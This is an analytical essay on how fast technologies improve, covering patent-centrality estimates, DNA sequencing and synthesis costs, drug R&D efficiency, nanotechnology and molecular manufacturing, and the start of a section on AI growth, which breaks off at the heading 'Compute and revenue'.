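Few technologies have cost records, and not many more have performance measurements. According to MIT News, Christopher Magee started collecting measurements in 2003, after noticing that many technologies were improving more slowly than Moore's law. For each one, he worked out which metrics represented it best. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that the collection covered 28 domains and 71 metrics. Magee's group later extended it to 30 domains, but according to MIT News' *A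 comprehensive study of technological change*, these account for less than 15% of US patents.

Magee and others then looked for features of patents that would predict the measured rates. Benson and Magee's *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* found that the rates correlated strongly with the importance, recency and "immediacy" of a domain's patents. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee's *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020) compared several predictors by repeatedly fitting them to some of the domains and predicting the rates of the rest. Centrality was the most reliable predictor. A patent has high centrality if many chains of citations run through it.

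Centrality may predict improvement rates because it reflects spillovers between domains. Inventors in a domain that builds on central patents can use advances from many other domains. For example, better lasers helped chip makers print smaller circuits.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the method to almost the whole US patent system. They began with two patent classification systems. The US system mainly reflects what an invention does, and the international one reflects the knowledge behind it. Patents that share a class in both should therefore form a technology domain. One such group contains about 20,000 patents on internal-combustion engines.

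Most of the 284,472 possible pairs of classes contain no patents. Singh and his colleagues kept the pairs whose classes shared at least 100 patents and more patents than expected by chance. The resulting 1,757 domains contain 97.2% of the patents, according to the journal version of their study, *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021).

A patent application for the method, *Systems and Methods to Estimate Rate of Improvement for All Technologies* (2024), contains the equation that turns centrality into a rate. With its correction term worked out, the equation is approximately

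K = 1.21 × exp(6.22X − 4.97)

Here K is the yearly improvement rate, not the size of a shock. X is the average centrality of the domain's patents three years after they were granted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers got the two numbers in the bracket by fitting the 30 measured domains. The factor of 1.21 corrects for fitting the logarithm of the rate, which would otherwise make the average rate too low.

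| Average centrality | Estimated improvement rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% a year |
| 0.5 | 19% a year |
| 0.7 | 65% a year |
| 0.9 | 227% a year |

The estimated rate of improvement nearly doubles with each extra 0.1 of centrality, so modest differences in how inventors cite each other lead to large differences in predicted progress.

### What the patent estimates show

According to MIT News, the estimated rates in the journal version range from 2% a year to 216% a year, with the highest for systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Integrated chips have a predicted rate of 42%, and the domains above that are mostly software and algorithms. The figures quoted earlier, 228.8% for network-management software and 36.5% for chips, come from the preprint.

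*What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* reproduces figures from the *Wall Street Journal* in which the average improvement rate across all domains is 19% and the rate for robotics is 18.5%. Robotics is probably improving faster than most technologies, rather than at a merely average rate as the newspaper concluded, because a few very fast software domains pull the average up.

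Singh and his colleagues found a weak link between a domain's improvement rate and its number of patents, but this is poorer evidence about research effort than it seems, because they estimated the rates from patents. Strictly, the result shows that patents in large domains are not much more central than those in small ones.

### How reliable the estimates are

Nobody has measured how fast most of the 1,757 domains improve. Triulzi and colleagues report that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in the measured rates. That is a strong result for a single predictor, but it leaves large errors for individual technologies. The version in *Systems and Methods to Estimate Rate of Improvement for All Technologies* accounts for 62%. Its squared errors total 10.68 across the 30 domains, which implies that a typical estimate is off by a factor of almost two. If the estimate is 19% a year, the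 true rate could easily be 10% or 35%.

The highest estimates are much less certain. The fastest measured domain improved by about 65% a year, at a centrality of about 0.7. Above that centrality, the estimates depend on the exponential formula still holding, and there is no data to check it. If the relationship flattened out, the fastest software might be improving by 80% or 100% a year rather than 216%. These estimates are the hardest to check because few people have measured progress in software over long periods.

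The estimates are also sensitive to technical choices. An earlier version of the method used the centrality of the patents a domain cites rather than the centrality of the domain's own patents. The two measures correlate at 0.97 across domains and give nearly identical rates for most of them. But the newer measure lowers the highest rate from 262% to 230% and changes one domain's estimate by 122 percentage points. Assigning each patent to a single domain instead of several changes some estimates by more than 60 points.

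Young technologies are mostly missing from the data, which stop in June 2015 and exclude more than 10,000 overlaps containing fewer than 100 patents each. The researchers acknowledge that these overlaps may include important emerging technologies.

The finding that most technologies improve slowly is more secure, because it depends on rates within the measured range. It could still be wrong if the 30 measured domains are unusual, since researchers tend to measure technologies that have a clear metric and a history of progress. *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* recommends taking the estimates "with a grain of salt" and measuring a random sample of domains to test them. A sample that deliberately included many fast software domains would be more useful, because a random one would contain few.

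### What a forecaster can borrow from other technologies

Technologies whose costs fall seem to have some things in common. An exponential decline in cost with random shocks describes most of them reasonably well, and once Farmer and Lafond adjusted for each technology's volatility, forecast errors grew in much the same way for all of them. They call it a bold assumption that every technology follows the same kind of random process, but their results support it for the technologies they kept in their sample.

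Technologies improve at different rates. The solar forecast's drift and typical shock came from solar prices alone, and other technologies provided only the correlation between shocks and the evidence that the method works. A forecaster with no past data on a new technology would also have to take the drift from other technologies. Over ten years, costs would halve at the median drift of the 53 technologies, but fall by a factor of almost 150 at the drift of transistors.

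## Growth in synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the engineering of living things by changing their DNA, for instance so that yeast makes a drug. Measures of the field's progress have changed at different rates, and not all have improved. Reading DNA became about 190,000 times cheaper between 2001 and 2022. Writing genes became more than a hundred times cheaper between 1999 and 2014, but advertised prices have fallen little since. By contrast, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for about sixty years.

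DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, whose order tells a cell what to make. Reading that order is called sequencing, and making new DNA is called synthesis. An engineer typically reads useful genes, designs a new sequence, orders the DNA, puts it into a cell and grows the cell to see what it does. The steps serve different purposes and require different knowledge, so each belongs to its own technology domain.

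### Reading DNA

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes the data, which show that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $3 million in January 2008 and $500 in May 2022. The biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson (2022) gives a 2013 price of $0.0000016 per base, or roughly $5,000 for a human genome of about three billion bases.

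| Period | Cost per genome | Total fall | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to January 2008 | $95 million to $3 million | 32-fold | 42% |
| January 2008 to October 2013 | $3 million to about $5,000 | 600-fold | 67% |
| October 2013 to May 2022 | about $5,000 to $500 | 10-fold | 24% |

Under Moore's law, cost halves every two years, a fall of 29% a year. The cost of DNA sequencing has fallen a little more slowly than that since 2013, but over the whole period its total fall was about 150 times as large as Moore's law would predict. DataHub overstates this gap because it puts the Moore's law fall over two decades at only 100-fold, when the correct figure is about 1,300-fold.

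The jump in 2008 came from replacing Sanger sequencing, which the centres had used until October 2007. In Sanger sequencing, a machine makes copies of a DNA fragment that stop at different points and sorts them by length in a thin tube, which handles one fragment at a time. The "second-generation" machines that replaced it fix millions of fragments to a surface and read one base from every fragment in each round of chemistry. The cost per genome fell by about 75% during 2008.

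A drawback of the new machines was that they read DNA in shorter pieces. According to NHGRI, Sanger machines read 500–600 bases at a time, and a good genome required reading each base about six times. The main second-generation machines read 75–150 bases at a time and needed 30-fold coverage. A laboratory that switched therefore had to read five times as many bases per genome, so the cost per base fell by a factor five times larger than the cost per genome did. A forecaster could get quite different drifts from the same machines, depending on whether they used cost per base or cost per genome.

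The task also got easier in 2008, when NHGRI began calculating its figures on the assumption that the laboratory already has a reference human genome to compare its results with. A species without one would need more coverage. The figures also exclude quality control and finding and interpreting genetic variants. If a hospital paid $500 per patient for sequencing and another $500 for that work, free sequencing would only halve the cost of a diagnosis.

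### The sequencing forecast and its outcome

Farmer and Lafond included the same data, adjusted for inflation, in their collection of cost records. Their 13 yearly points for sequencing appear to run from 2001 to 2013. The drift is −0.84, a fall of 57% a year, and the typical yearly shock is 0.83, both the largest in size of any technology they studied.

Over ten years, this drift implies a median fall in cost by a factor of e^8.4, or about 4,400. With 12 yearly changes, the bracketed term in the error rule is 10 + 10²/12, or 18.3. Multiplying its square root by 0.83 gives a standard deviation of 3.55 in the logarithm of cost, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 35 in either direction.

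A forecaster who started from $5,000 in October 2013 would therefore have expected a genome to cost about $1.10 in October 2023. The model gives a two-in-three chance of a cost between 3 cents and $39, and a 95% chance of a cost between 0.1 cents and $1,400.

NHGRI's figures end in May 2022, when the central forecast would have been about $4 and the actual cost was about $500, more than a hundred times higher. The forecast range was so wide that this was a miss of only about 1.5 standard deviations, or 1.1 after correcting for correlated shocks. The outcome is therefore not evidence against the error rule, but it shows that the central forecast was a poor guide by itself.

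Prices since 2022 are still far above the central forecast. *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024), a page by the sequencing-machine maker Complete Genomics, refers to a "sub-$100 genome" in its title. *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, by the think tank CFG, gives €100–200 as the lowest price. Even $100 would be about 90 times the central forecast for 2023, and advertised prices may leave out labour and equipment costs that NHGRI includes.

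The forecast missed partly because its drift included a one-time change of method. About two-thirds of the fall in cost up to 2013, measured in logarithms, came after January 2008. A random walk treats such a jump as an ordinary shock, so the jump raises both the projected rate of decline and the uncertainty. A forecaster who knew that the centres had finished switching might have returned to the pre-2008 rate of 42% a year. That rate gives about $45 for May 2022, still only one-eleventh of the actual cost, so progress must have slowed for other reasons too. Weak competition may be one of them, since a single company, Illumina, sold most of the machines.

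Sequencing is still improving. In an update on his blog, synthesis (2025), Carlson bases his latest figures on the UG 100, a machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year at 30-fold coverage, or about 7 trillion bases a day. His 2012 figure for the most productive equipment was 54 billion bases per person per day. If one person looks after one UG 100, productivity has risen by about 46% a year since then.

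### Writing DNA

Carlson began collecting prices in 2000, when he had to phone laboratories to ask what they paid. A reviewer of his first paper on the subject, published in 2003, objected, saying he knew of no data suggesting that sequencing was improving exponentially. *The Economist* later popularised the name "Carlson curves". Carlson says the curves are just data, not a law of the universe. He now recommends NHGRI's figures for sequencing, which is sensible because his own sequencing prices drop a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015 without explanation.

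His curves are still the best long series for synthesis. They show short strands, called oligos, separately from whole genes, which manufacturers assemble from oligos. The last row of the table comes from BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026), which lists the prices that four suppliers advertised in August 2026.

| Year | Oligos made in columns, per base | Genes, per base |
|---|---|---|
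| 1999 | – | $25 |
| 2003 | $0.15 | $4 |
| 2006 | $0.10 | $1 |
| 2010 | $0.07 | $0.35 |
| 2014 | $0.06 | $0.15 |
| 2017 | $0.05 | $0.02 |
| 2026 (advertised) | – | $0.07–0.15 |

Gene synthesis prices fell by 29% a year from 1999 to 2014, halving about every two years. Column-made oligos improved by only about 6% a year between 2006 and 2017.

Whether gene prices have levelled off depends on how much one trusts the 2017 figure. The table shows prices at least tripling since then, but probably because the two sources measure different things. Carlson relies on price surveys and industry interviews, which may include discounts for large customers, while BioBricks lists suppliers' publicly advertised prices. The advertised prices of 2026 imply a fall of at most 6% a year from Carlson's 2014 figure, before adjusting for inflation, and no fall at the two most expensive suppliers. A market report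 cited in *DNA storage*, a recent review, gives $0.09, which fits the range of advertised prices.

The price of an ordinary gene has probably nearly levelled off since the mid-2010s, although large buyers may be getting lower prices. The manufacturer Twist Bioscience once said that researchers could greatly scale up their experiments if the price fell to $0.02 per base. According to BioBricks, Twist now advertises $0.07 per base.

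Oligos can be far cheaper than this. Machines used to make them one at a time in small columns, but newer ones make thousands or millions side by side on a silicon chip. Carlson reports that these oligos cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base, though he finds the prices difficult to pin down. According to *On-Chip DNA Assembly via Dielectrophoresis*, gene prices have not fallen as far because manufacturers have miniaturized oligo synthesis but not the assembly and purification that follow.

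Each base of the gene appears in two or three overlapping oligos, so even at the top price of $0.001 per base, the raw DNA accounts for at most about 4% of a gene price of $0.07 per base. Making the oligos free would hardly change the price of a gene. The remaining costs limit how far the price can fall, as fuel costs do in a coal-fired power station, but here engineers may still be able to reduce them.

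Manufacturers can't avoid assembling DNA from short strands simply by making longer ones, because they add bases one at a time and a small share of strands fails at each step. *DNA storage* calculates that if 99% succeed at each step, about 30% of strands are complete after 120 steps and 13% after 200. After 1,000 steps, enough to make a typical gene, only 0.004% would be complete. Raising that to 30% would require each step to succeed 99.88% of the time.

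Synthetic DNA also lacks a source of demand that transistors have. A better computer chip contains more transistors, so demand for transistors grows as chips improve. A company that makes a drug in yeast needs many versions of a gene while experimenting, but once it has chosen one, it never needs to buy that gene again. Carlson estimates that the price of DNA fell about as fast as demand grew, so the industry's revenue stayed nearly flat for ten years. Many suppliers sold DNA below cost and went bankrupt. He expects that prices may sometimes rise as a result, which would interrupt the exponential decline.

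Productivity data can't settle the matter. Carlson's series for writing DNA reaches 2.5 million bases per person per day in 2007, and he says that nobody has released relevant figures for new synthesis machines since 2008. Suppliers now build their own machines and keep the details private. The widely reproduced graph in *DNA synthesis technologies to close the gene writing gap* (2023) has synthesis data only for column-based instruments. It shows a huge gap between reading and writing DNA, but leaving out the newer writing machines may account for some of that gap.

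### What the 5.6% estimate measures

Singh and colleagues estimate from patents that "enzymatic reactions for synthesis/detection/amplification of biological molecules" improve by 5.6% a year, the slowest rate among their 50 largest domains. At that rate, performance doubles in about twelve years. At the average rate of cost decline that Farmer and Lafond estimate for DNA sequencing, the amount of sequencing a dollar buys doubled every ten months.

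The sequencing figure is a measured cost for one service over 12 years. The 5.6% rate is an estimate based on the centrality of 59,221 patents. Given the method's typical error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, which is still far from the rate for sequencing.

The two figures also cover mostly different inventions. Patent offices file many sequencing methods under international class C12Q, while this domain uses C12N, which covers enzymes, microorganisms and genetic engineering. Second-generation sequencing borrowed heavily from cameras, optics and computing. Singh and colleagues estimate that a domain that includes image analysis improves by 42% a year, and semiconductor devices by 43%. Sequencing may have improved so fast because much of the work of reading DNA became taking and processing pictures.

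Neither number is a rate for synthetic biology as a whole. Someone forecasting the cost of reading a genome should probably start with the 24% yearly fall since 2013. For a project that depends on getting an enzyme to work in an unfamiliar cell, a rate of 5.6% seems more appropriate, but the evidence for it is weak.

### Cells that copy themselves

Living things add another kind of exponential growth because they reproduce. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) calls biotechnology a general-purpose technology because people can grow whatever bioengineers learn to encode in DNA, wherever they need it. Carlson points out in *On DNA and Transistors* that a production organism copies its engineered DNA each time it reproduces, so the manufacturer gets the copies without paying for more synthesis.

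Bacteria don't improve by copying themselves, and they stop dividing when food or oxygen runs out. If a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram and its descendants kept dividing every half hour, they would weigh about 80 billion tonnes after two days.

Engineers measure improvement by how much product they get per litre of culture, per hour and per gram of sugar. Chemistry limits the yield per gram of sugar, and cheaper DNA would not raise that limit. A gram of glucose can yield at most 0.51 grams of ethanol, so a yeast that already produces 0.46 grams can improve by only 11%.

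### Engineering a working strain

No yearly data seem to exist on how long it takes to engineer a useful organism. The available figures are separate estimates for projects with very different goals. In *Engineering Cellular Metabolism*, Nielsen and Keasling (2016) estimated that developing a commercial strain typically takes six to eight years and costs more than $50 million.

Teams can now produce a first version much faster. *A Pressure Test to Make 10 Molecules in 90 Days* (2018) describes how Casini and colleagues had three months to engineer organisms that would make ten molecules they did not know in advance. They built 215 strains and produced the requested molecule, or a close relative, in six of the ten cases. But much work remains between showing that a cell can make a molecule and producing it cheaply by the tonne, so the test doesn't show that development times have fallen from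 years to months.

Synthetic DNA is now a small part of a project's cost. A design with ten genes of 1,500 bases each needs about $1,050 of DNA at $0.07 per base, compared with $60,000 at the 2003 price. A thousand such designs would cost about $1 million, so even free DNA would reduce the cost of a $50 million project by only 2%.

Cheaper DNA lets engineers test more designs, but interactions between the parts of a cell can make those designs harder to improve. A new set of genes competes with the cell's own for energy and raw materials, and it may produce toxic compounds. Changing one gene can therefore change how well the others work. Interactions like these slowed improvement in the trial-and-error model of McNerney and colleagues. Engineers can also test only a small fraction of the possible designs. Ten genes with five possible activity levels each give almost ten million combinations,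 so a laboratory that tested 10,000 would cover about 0.1% of them.

Each round of testing also takes time. Growing a billion cells from one takes 30 doublings, which is 15 hours for bacteria that divide every half hour but a month for human cells that divide once a day. Suppose a round takes eight weeks, two of them spent waiting for DNA. Instant delivery would let the team do a third more rounds a year, but after that, progress in synthesis would not make the rounds any shorter. Better design software, including AI, might help more by reducing the number of rounds.

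### New drugs per research dollar

Medicine has a much longer record of results. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They called the pattern "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

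The size of the decline depends on how research effort is measured. Bloom and his co-authors found only a fivefold fall between 1970 and 2015, partly because they adjusted spending for skilled wages, which rose faster than prices in general. Approvals are also a crude measure of results, because a drug that cures a common disease counts the same as one that slightly improves on an existing treatment. Most of these drugs did not involve synthetic biology, so Eroom's law is evidence about the obstacles the field's products face in medicine rather than a measure of the field's growth rate.

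The decline is striking because the tools were improving at the same time. Scannell and his colleagues note that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Their explanations include stricter regulators and the need for each new drug to beat the good, cheap ones that already exist. They also suspect that companies relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules.

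Scannell and Bosley developed that last idea in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). A company that screens a million molecules in a laboratory test will find those that do best in the test, which may not be those that help patients. In their model, raising the correlation between test results and benefit to patients by 0.1 can be worth more than screening ten times as many molecules. If companies first developed drugs for the diseases that had good tests, the remaining diseases had worse ones, and cheaper screening could easily have failed to make up for the difference.

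Trials in people then add years that faster laboratory work cannot remove. If a drug's benefit shows up only after five years, the trial has to last at least that long. Large trials are also expensive, and most drugs that enter them fail.

In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that drug approvals per research dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then began to rise. Better genetic evidence about which drugs to pursue may have helped, and so may a shift towards rare diseases, for which regulators often accept smaller trials. A forecaster extending Eroom's law from 2010 would have expected approvals per dollar to halve by 2019.

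## Growth in nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices with parts between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a DNA double helix is about two nanometres wide. Lists of exponential technologies often include nanotechnology. *Exponential Life* (Lund and Safouhi, 2019), for example, lists it alongside 3D printing and AI. The best evidence that nanotechnology is improving exponentially comes from computer chips, but chips were improving exponentially long before their parts were smaller than 100 nanometres.

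### A field defined by size

StatNano's *Nanoparticle*, a page on a nanotechnology statistics website, quotes the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's definition of a nanoparticle as a particle of any shape between 1 and 100 nanometres. Because this definition is based on size rather than function, it includes both a particle that carries a drug and one that strengthens a plastic. An engineer would judge the first by how much of the drug reaches the right tissue and the second by how much load the plastic can bear.

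Progress in nanotechnology can mean making things smaller or larger, depending on the branch. Chip makers try to make transistors smaller, while researchers who build with DNA try to make larger structures.

In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler used "nanotechnology" in a narrower sense, for machines that would build products by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. Scientists and funders then applied the word to almost any work at the nanometre scale, and Drexler started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing". In 2003, Ray Kurzweil told a committee of the US Congress, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, that ordinary electronics already met the wider definition.

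### Papers, patents and sales

Nanotechnology has no shared performance metric, so people who track the field usually count papers, patents, funding or sales. StatNano's *Nanotechnology Publications* reports about 2.5 million articles up to 2022, with annual growth of about 12.6% that had recently slowed. StatNano's *Top 10 Countries by Nanotechnology Publications in 2024* (2025) reports more than 256,000 articles for 2024, a provisional rise of about 4%. Output doubles in about six years at 12.6% annual growth and in about eighteen years at 4%. Publishing could slow in this way even while the materials themselves improved faster than ever.

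Part of the earlier growth may also have come from relabelling. Suppose scientists write 100,000 papers a year about very small particles, and over ten years the share that mention "nano" rises from 20% to 80%. A keyword search would show growth of 15% a year with no increase in research. Kurzweil said in his testimony that adding tiny particles to materials was not very different from what manufacturers had done for decades. By StatNano's count, articles on nanotechnology made up around 10% of all articles in the Web of Science database between 2000 and 2019, a large share for one technology.

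Patent counts have the same weakness. StatNano's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) summarises a Chinese report that found about 1.08 million nanotechnology patents from 2000 to 2025, mainly by keyword search with some manual checking. China had 43% of them and the United States 12%. StatNano describes the patents as "filed" in one place and "granted" in another, which matters because patent offices reject many applications. The patents also cover very different products. India's are strong in drug delivery, South Korea's in displays and data storage, and Australia's in mining and environmental monitoring. According to the report, patent counts are not a sufficient measure of strength.

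Funding is research effort by definition. *Global nanotechnology development from 1991 to 2012* traces US National Science Foundation support to a nanoparticle programme that began in 1991. More money should lead to more research, but it also gives chemists a reason to describe their work as nanotechnology in grant applications.

Market figures are probably the least useful measure of growth in nanotechnology, although they are the most impressive. China Daily (2025) cites a white paper that projected a world market of $1.5 trillion by the end of 2025, after growth of more than 17% a year since 2018. That implies a market of roughly $500 billion in 2018. The total depends on whether analysts count the value of the nanoscale part or of the whole product. It can also jump when a product crosses the 100-nanometre threshold. If a chip maker shrinks its transistors from 130 nanometres to 90, an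 analyst could move all of its revenue into the nanotechnology market, even if it sold no more chips than before. The white paper also puts employment at Chinese nanotechnology companies at 9.92 million, which almost certainly includes many people who never work on anything nanoscale.

### Chips

Transistor density has the longest good record, growing by about 35% a year for decades, according to figures from Bloom et al. Density depends on area, so the length of a transistor and the space around it must have shrunk by about 14% a year, or 4.5-fold per decade.

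Direct measurements of length are harder to compare. Dennard's experimental transistors of 1974 had dimensions of about a micron (1,000 nanometres), and the most advanced commercial chips of 2004 had gates (the parts that switch the current) about 50 nanometres wide. This is a 20-fold reduction in thirty years, or 9.5% a year. Commercial transistors must have shrunk faster, because those of 1974 were larger than Dennard's. Newer generations have names such as "3-nanometre" that no longer match the length of any part, so density is the safer measure.

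Most of the record of rising chip density comes from before chips counted as nanotechnology. Chip features shrank below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, but density did not grow faster as a result. Clock speeds levelled off soon afterwards, when Dennard scaling broke down. Forecasters can use the density record to predict progress in chips, but it gives little reason to expect nanoscale drugs or coatings to improve at the same rate.

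### Nanomaterials and DNA origami

Nanomaterial prices are closer to what most people mean by progress in the field, but they can mislead when they combine different products. Carbon nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms; some conduct electricity like metals and others are semiconductors. A mixed powder that strengthens plastic is a different product from a pure batch of semiconducting tubes for electronics. A price series would have to keep the type and purity fixed, or a shift in sales towards cheap powder would look like technical improvement.

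Researchers make DNA origami by folding one long strand of DNA, the scaffold, into a shape using many short strands, called staples, that each pin two or more parts of it together. *Biotechnological mass production of DNA origami* explains that viruses could already produce the scaffold cheaply, but laboratories had to make the staples by costly chemical or enzymatic methods. Hendrik Dietz's team in Munich got viruses to produce both by putting the scaffold and staples into one long strand, along with pieces of DNA that cut the strand apart when zinc is added. The viruses multiplied in bacteria in a two-litre vessel, and the cut pieces assembled into 163 milligrams of rods, each 70 nanometres long.

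According to Nano Magazine's *DNA origami hits the big time* (2017), the researchers estimated that a contract manufacturer could make DNA origami this way for 18 cents per milligram, at least 1,000 times cheaper than conventional methods. *DNA origami surpasses important thresholds* (2017) adds that the university made several grams of four different objects.

The thousandfold reduction compares two methods at the same moment, so it gives no yearly rate, and one of the costs is only an estimate. Like the switch to new sequencing machines in 2008, it is a change of method that may not happen again. The saving applies to making many copies of one design, and a researcher who wants to try a new shape still has to prepare new DNA for the viruses. Even at 18 cents per milligram, a pound of DNA origami would cost about $82,000, whereas Kurzweil predicted in 2003 that the nanotechnology of the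 2020s would make virtually any product for pennies per pound.

| Series | Figures | Does it give an improvement rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | over 256,000 in 2024, up about 4% | no, it measures research output |
| Patents | 1.08 million from 2000 to 2025 | no, it depends on labels and filing habits |
| Market size | $1.5 trillion projected for 2025 | no, it measures sales |
| Transistor density | up about 35% a year for decades | yes, for chips |
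| Cost of DNA origami | from at least $180 to $0.18 per milligram, 2017 | no, it compares two methods at one date |

### Kurzweil's claim about shrinking machines

Kurzweil proposed a common metric for the whole field, the size of technology. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he says that technology is shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, and that this has been "very consistent over many decades". In his 2003 testimony, he applies the figure to both electronic and mechanical technologies and concludes that most technology will be nanotechnology by the 2020s.

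Kurzweil's figure of 5.6 per decade looks very much like the rate implied by Moore's law. If transistor density doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade, and lengths shrink by a factor of √(2⁵), or about 5.66. Kurzweil may have measured mechanical devices separately and found the same rate, but neither statement includes the measurements. He later lowered the figure to about four. Over thirty years, a factor of 5.6 per decade makes things 176 times smaller, while a factor of four makes them 64 times smaller.

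His later graph of mechanical devices cites just six publications, from 1967 to 2004. They describe machines with different jobs, including a transistor with a vibrating gate, an array of tiny mirrors, a device driven by a biological motor and a molecular "elevator". A line through their sizes therefore shows that researchers have built smaller and smaller machines, but not that any one kind of machine shrank at a steady rate.

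Two other data points don't fit Kurzweil's original rate, a 5.6-fold reduction in size per decade. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman challenged engineers to build a working electric motor no larger than a cube 1/64 of an inch (about 0.4 millimetres) wide, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes sliding mechanical logic elements about 30 microns in size that engineers at the University of Minnesota made in 1990. That is a 13-fold reduction in 31 years, or 2.3-fold per decade. At Kurzweil's rate, the 1990 devices would have been about 2 microns across. The comparison is rough, because a motor is not a logic element and Feynman's figure was a target.

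The forecast for the 2020s would not follow even if the rate were right. At that rate, a part one millimetre wide in 2003 would take more than fifty years to shrink to 100 nanometres. Manufacturers also have no reason to shrink many machines. Wind turbines, for instance, have become cheaper partly by getting bigger.

### Drexler's molecular factories

Molecular manufacturing needs separate treatment because nobody has built a molecular factory, so there is no record of cost or performance. In the letters in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler describes a desktop factory that contains computers, conveyors and positioning devices of many sizes. The smallest devices would press reactive molecules together at chosen spots, a process called mechanosynthesis. Larger devices would join the resulting parts into bigger parts, and eventually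 into products large enough to see and hold, which could include another factory.

Small machines could be very productive for their weight. If a robot arm shrinks a million-fold and its tip moves at the same speed, the tip travels a millionth of the distance and the arm can work a million times as often. If the original arm handled its own weight in parts once a second, the small arm would handle its own weight in parts a million times a second. This gain comes from the change in size, so repeating it would require shrinking the arm again.

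A single molecular assembly device would work too slowly to be useful. Drexler expects each device to perform about a million reactions a second. If every reaction adds two carbon atoms, one device would need about 800 million years to assemble a gram. Making a gram in an hour would take about seven trillion devices. Factories that build factories are meant to supply that many, since 43 doublings turn one device into almost nine trillion.

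If each factory takes a time T to build a copy and all the copies keep working, their number after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start. This is exponential assembly. A one-kilogram factory that copied itself daily would grow into about a million tonnes of factories in thirty days. On the last day, they would need more than 500,000 tonnes of raw material, so supplies, energy or waste heat would stop the growth soon afterwards.

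As with bacteria, copying the machines does not improve them. Every factory in the example is as fast on day 30 as the first was on day 1, so the improvement rate is zero. It would be above zero if engineers reduced T, or the material and energy needed per kilogram of product, year after year.

Copying could still make products much cheaper once, by removing most of the cost of the machinery. Wright's law doesn't apply to the thirty doublings, however, because copying a fixed design doesn't improve the design or how it is made, and the raw materials don't get cheaper. With a 20% fall per doubling, the law would predict a 99.9% drop in cost within a month.

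### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a family of hollow carbon molecules, thought such machines were physically impossible. In 2001 he argued that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as quoted in an account of the dispute by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. He reasoned that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms near it, which would take more fingers than there is room for. The atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off.

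Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He argued that a machine needs to position only the molecule, because the atoms in it are already bonded to their neighbours, and that enzymes also work without fingers. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that the ones we know need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He meant that enzyme-like tools could not make most of what Drexler wanted to build, so the Foresight Institute reads him generously when it presents this as agreement that assemblers could work with such tools.

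Drexler then said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioners, rather than a liquid, would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or make something else. Smalley answered that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably must be "very, very short".

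Smalley had weak grounds for concluding that any precise tool must need what known enzymes need. Chemists make diamond and semiconductors without water, as Drexler pointed out, though they do not choose where each molecule reacts. Smalley's doubt about the number of usable reactions is harder to answer, because a factory that copies itself must be able to make every part it contains.

A molecular manufacturing system must also make parts accurately. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of parts that need 1,000 steps will be perfect, but only one in 22,000 of those that need 10,000. Drexler claims that such a system would be as reliable as digital switches, and he proposes spare components to cover the failures. He based the claim on theory, and in 2003 he had no working system to test it on.

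### Building with atoms in 2026

Experiments have since come slightly closer to what Drexler described. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can work on a surface one atom at a time. They prepared reactive spots on hydrogen-coated silicon, then transferred pairs of carbon atoms to those spots from molecules on another surface. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) covers both this kind of transfer and the removal of atoms.

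This counts against the strongest version of Smalley's argument, since the researchers put the carbon where they wanted it without an enzyme or a liquid. It doesn't show how many other reactions can work this way. Cowie and colleagues write that researchers had recently demonstrated single operations but had not yet used them to assemble larger bonded structures in a controlled way. To build upwards from a surface, researchers must hit the chosen spots reliably and then carry out further reactions on whatever is already there.

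A machine that copies itself is much further off, and forecasters can't predict when it might arrive from one demonstration, because a single result doesn't show a rate of progress. They would need several years of figures on how many placements a machine makes per hour and what share succeed.

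## Growth in artificial intelligence

Claims that artificial intelligence is growing exponentially can refer to the computing power and money that go into it, the cost of a given level of ability, or what the best systems can do. All three have changed quickly, but at different rates. The computation used to train leading models doubled every five or six months between 2010 and 2024. The length of the software tasks that the best models can complete has doubled every three to seven months, depending on the period measured.

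Most of this evidence concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions or write code. A model becomes an agent when developers give it tools and let it carry out a task over many steps.

### Compute and revenue

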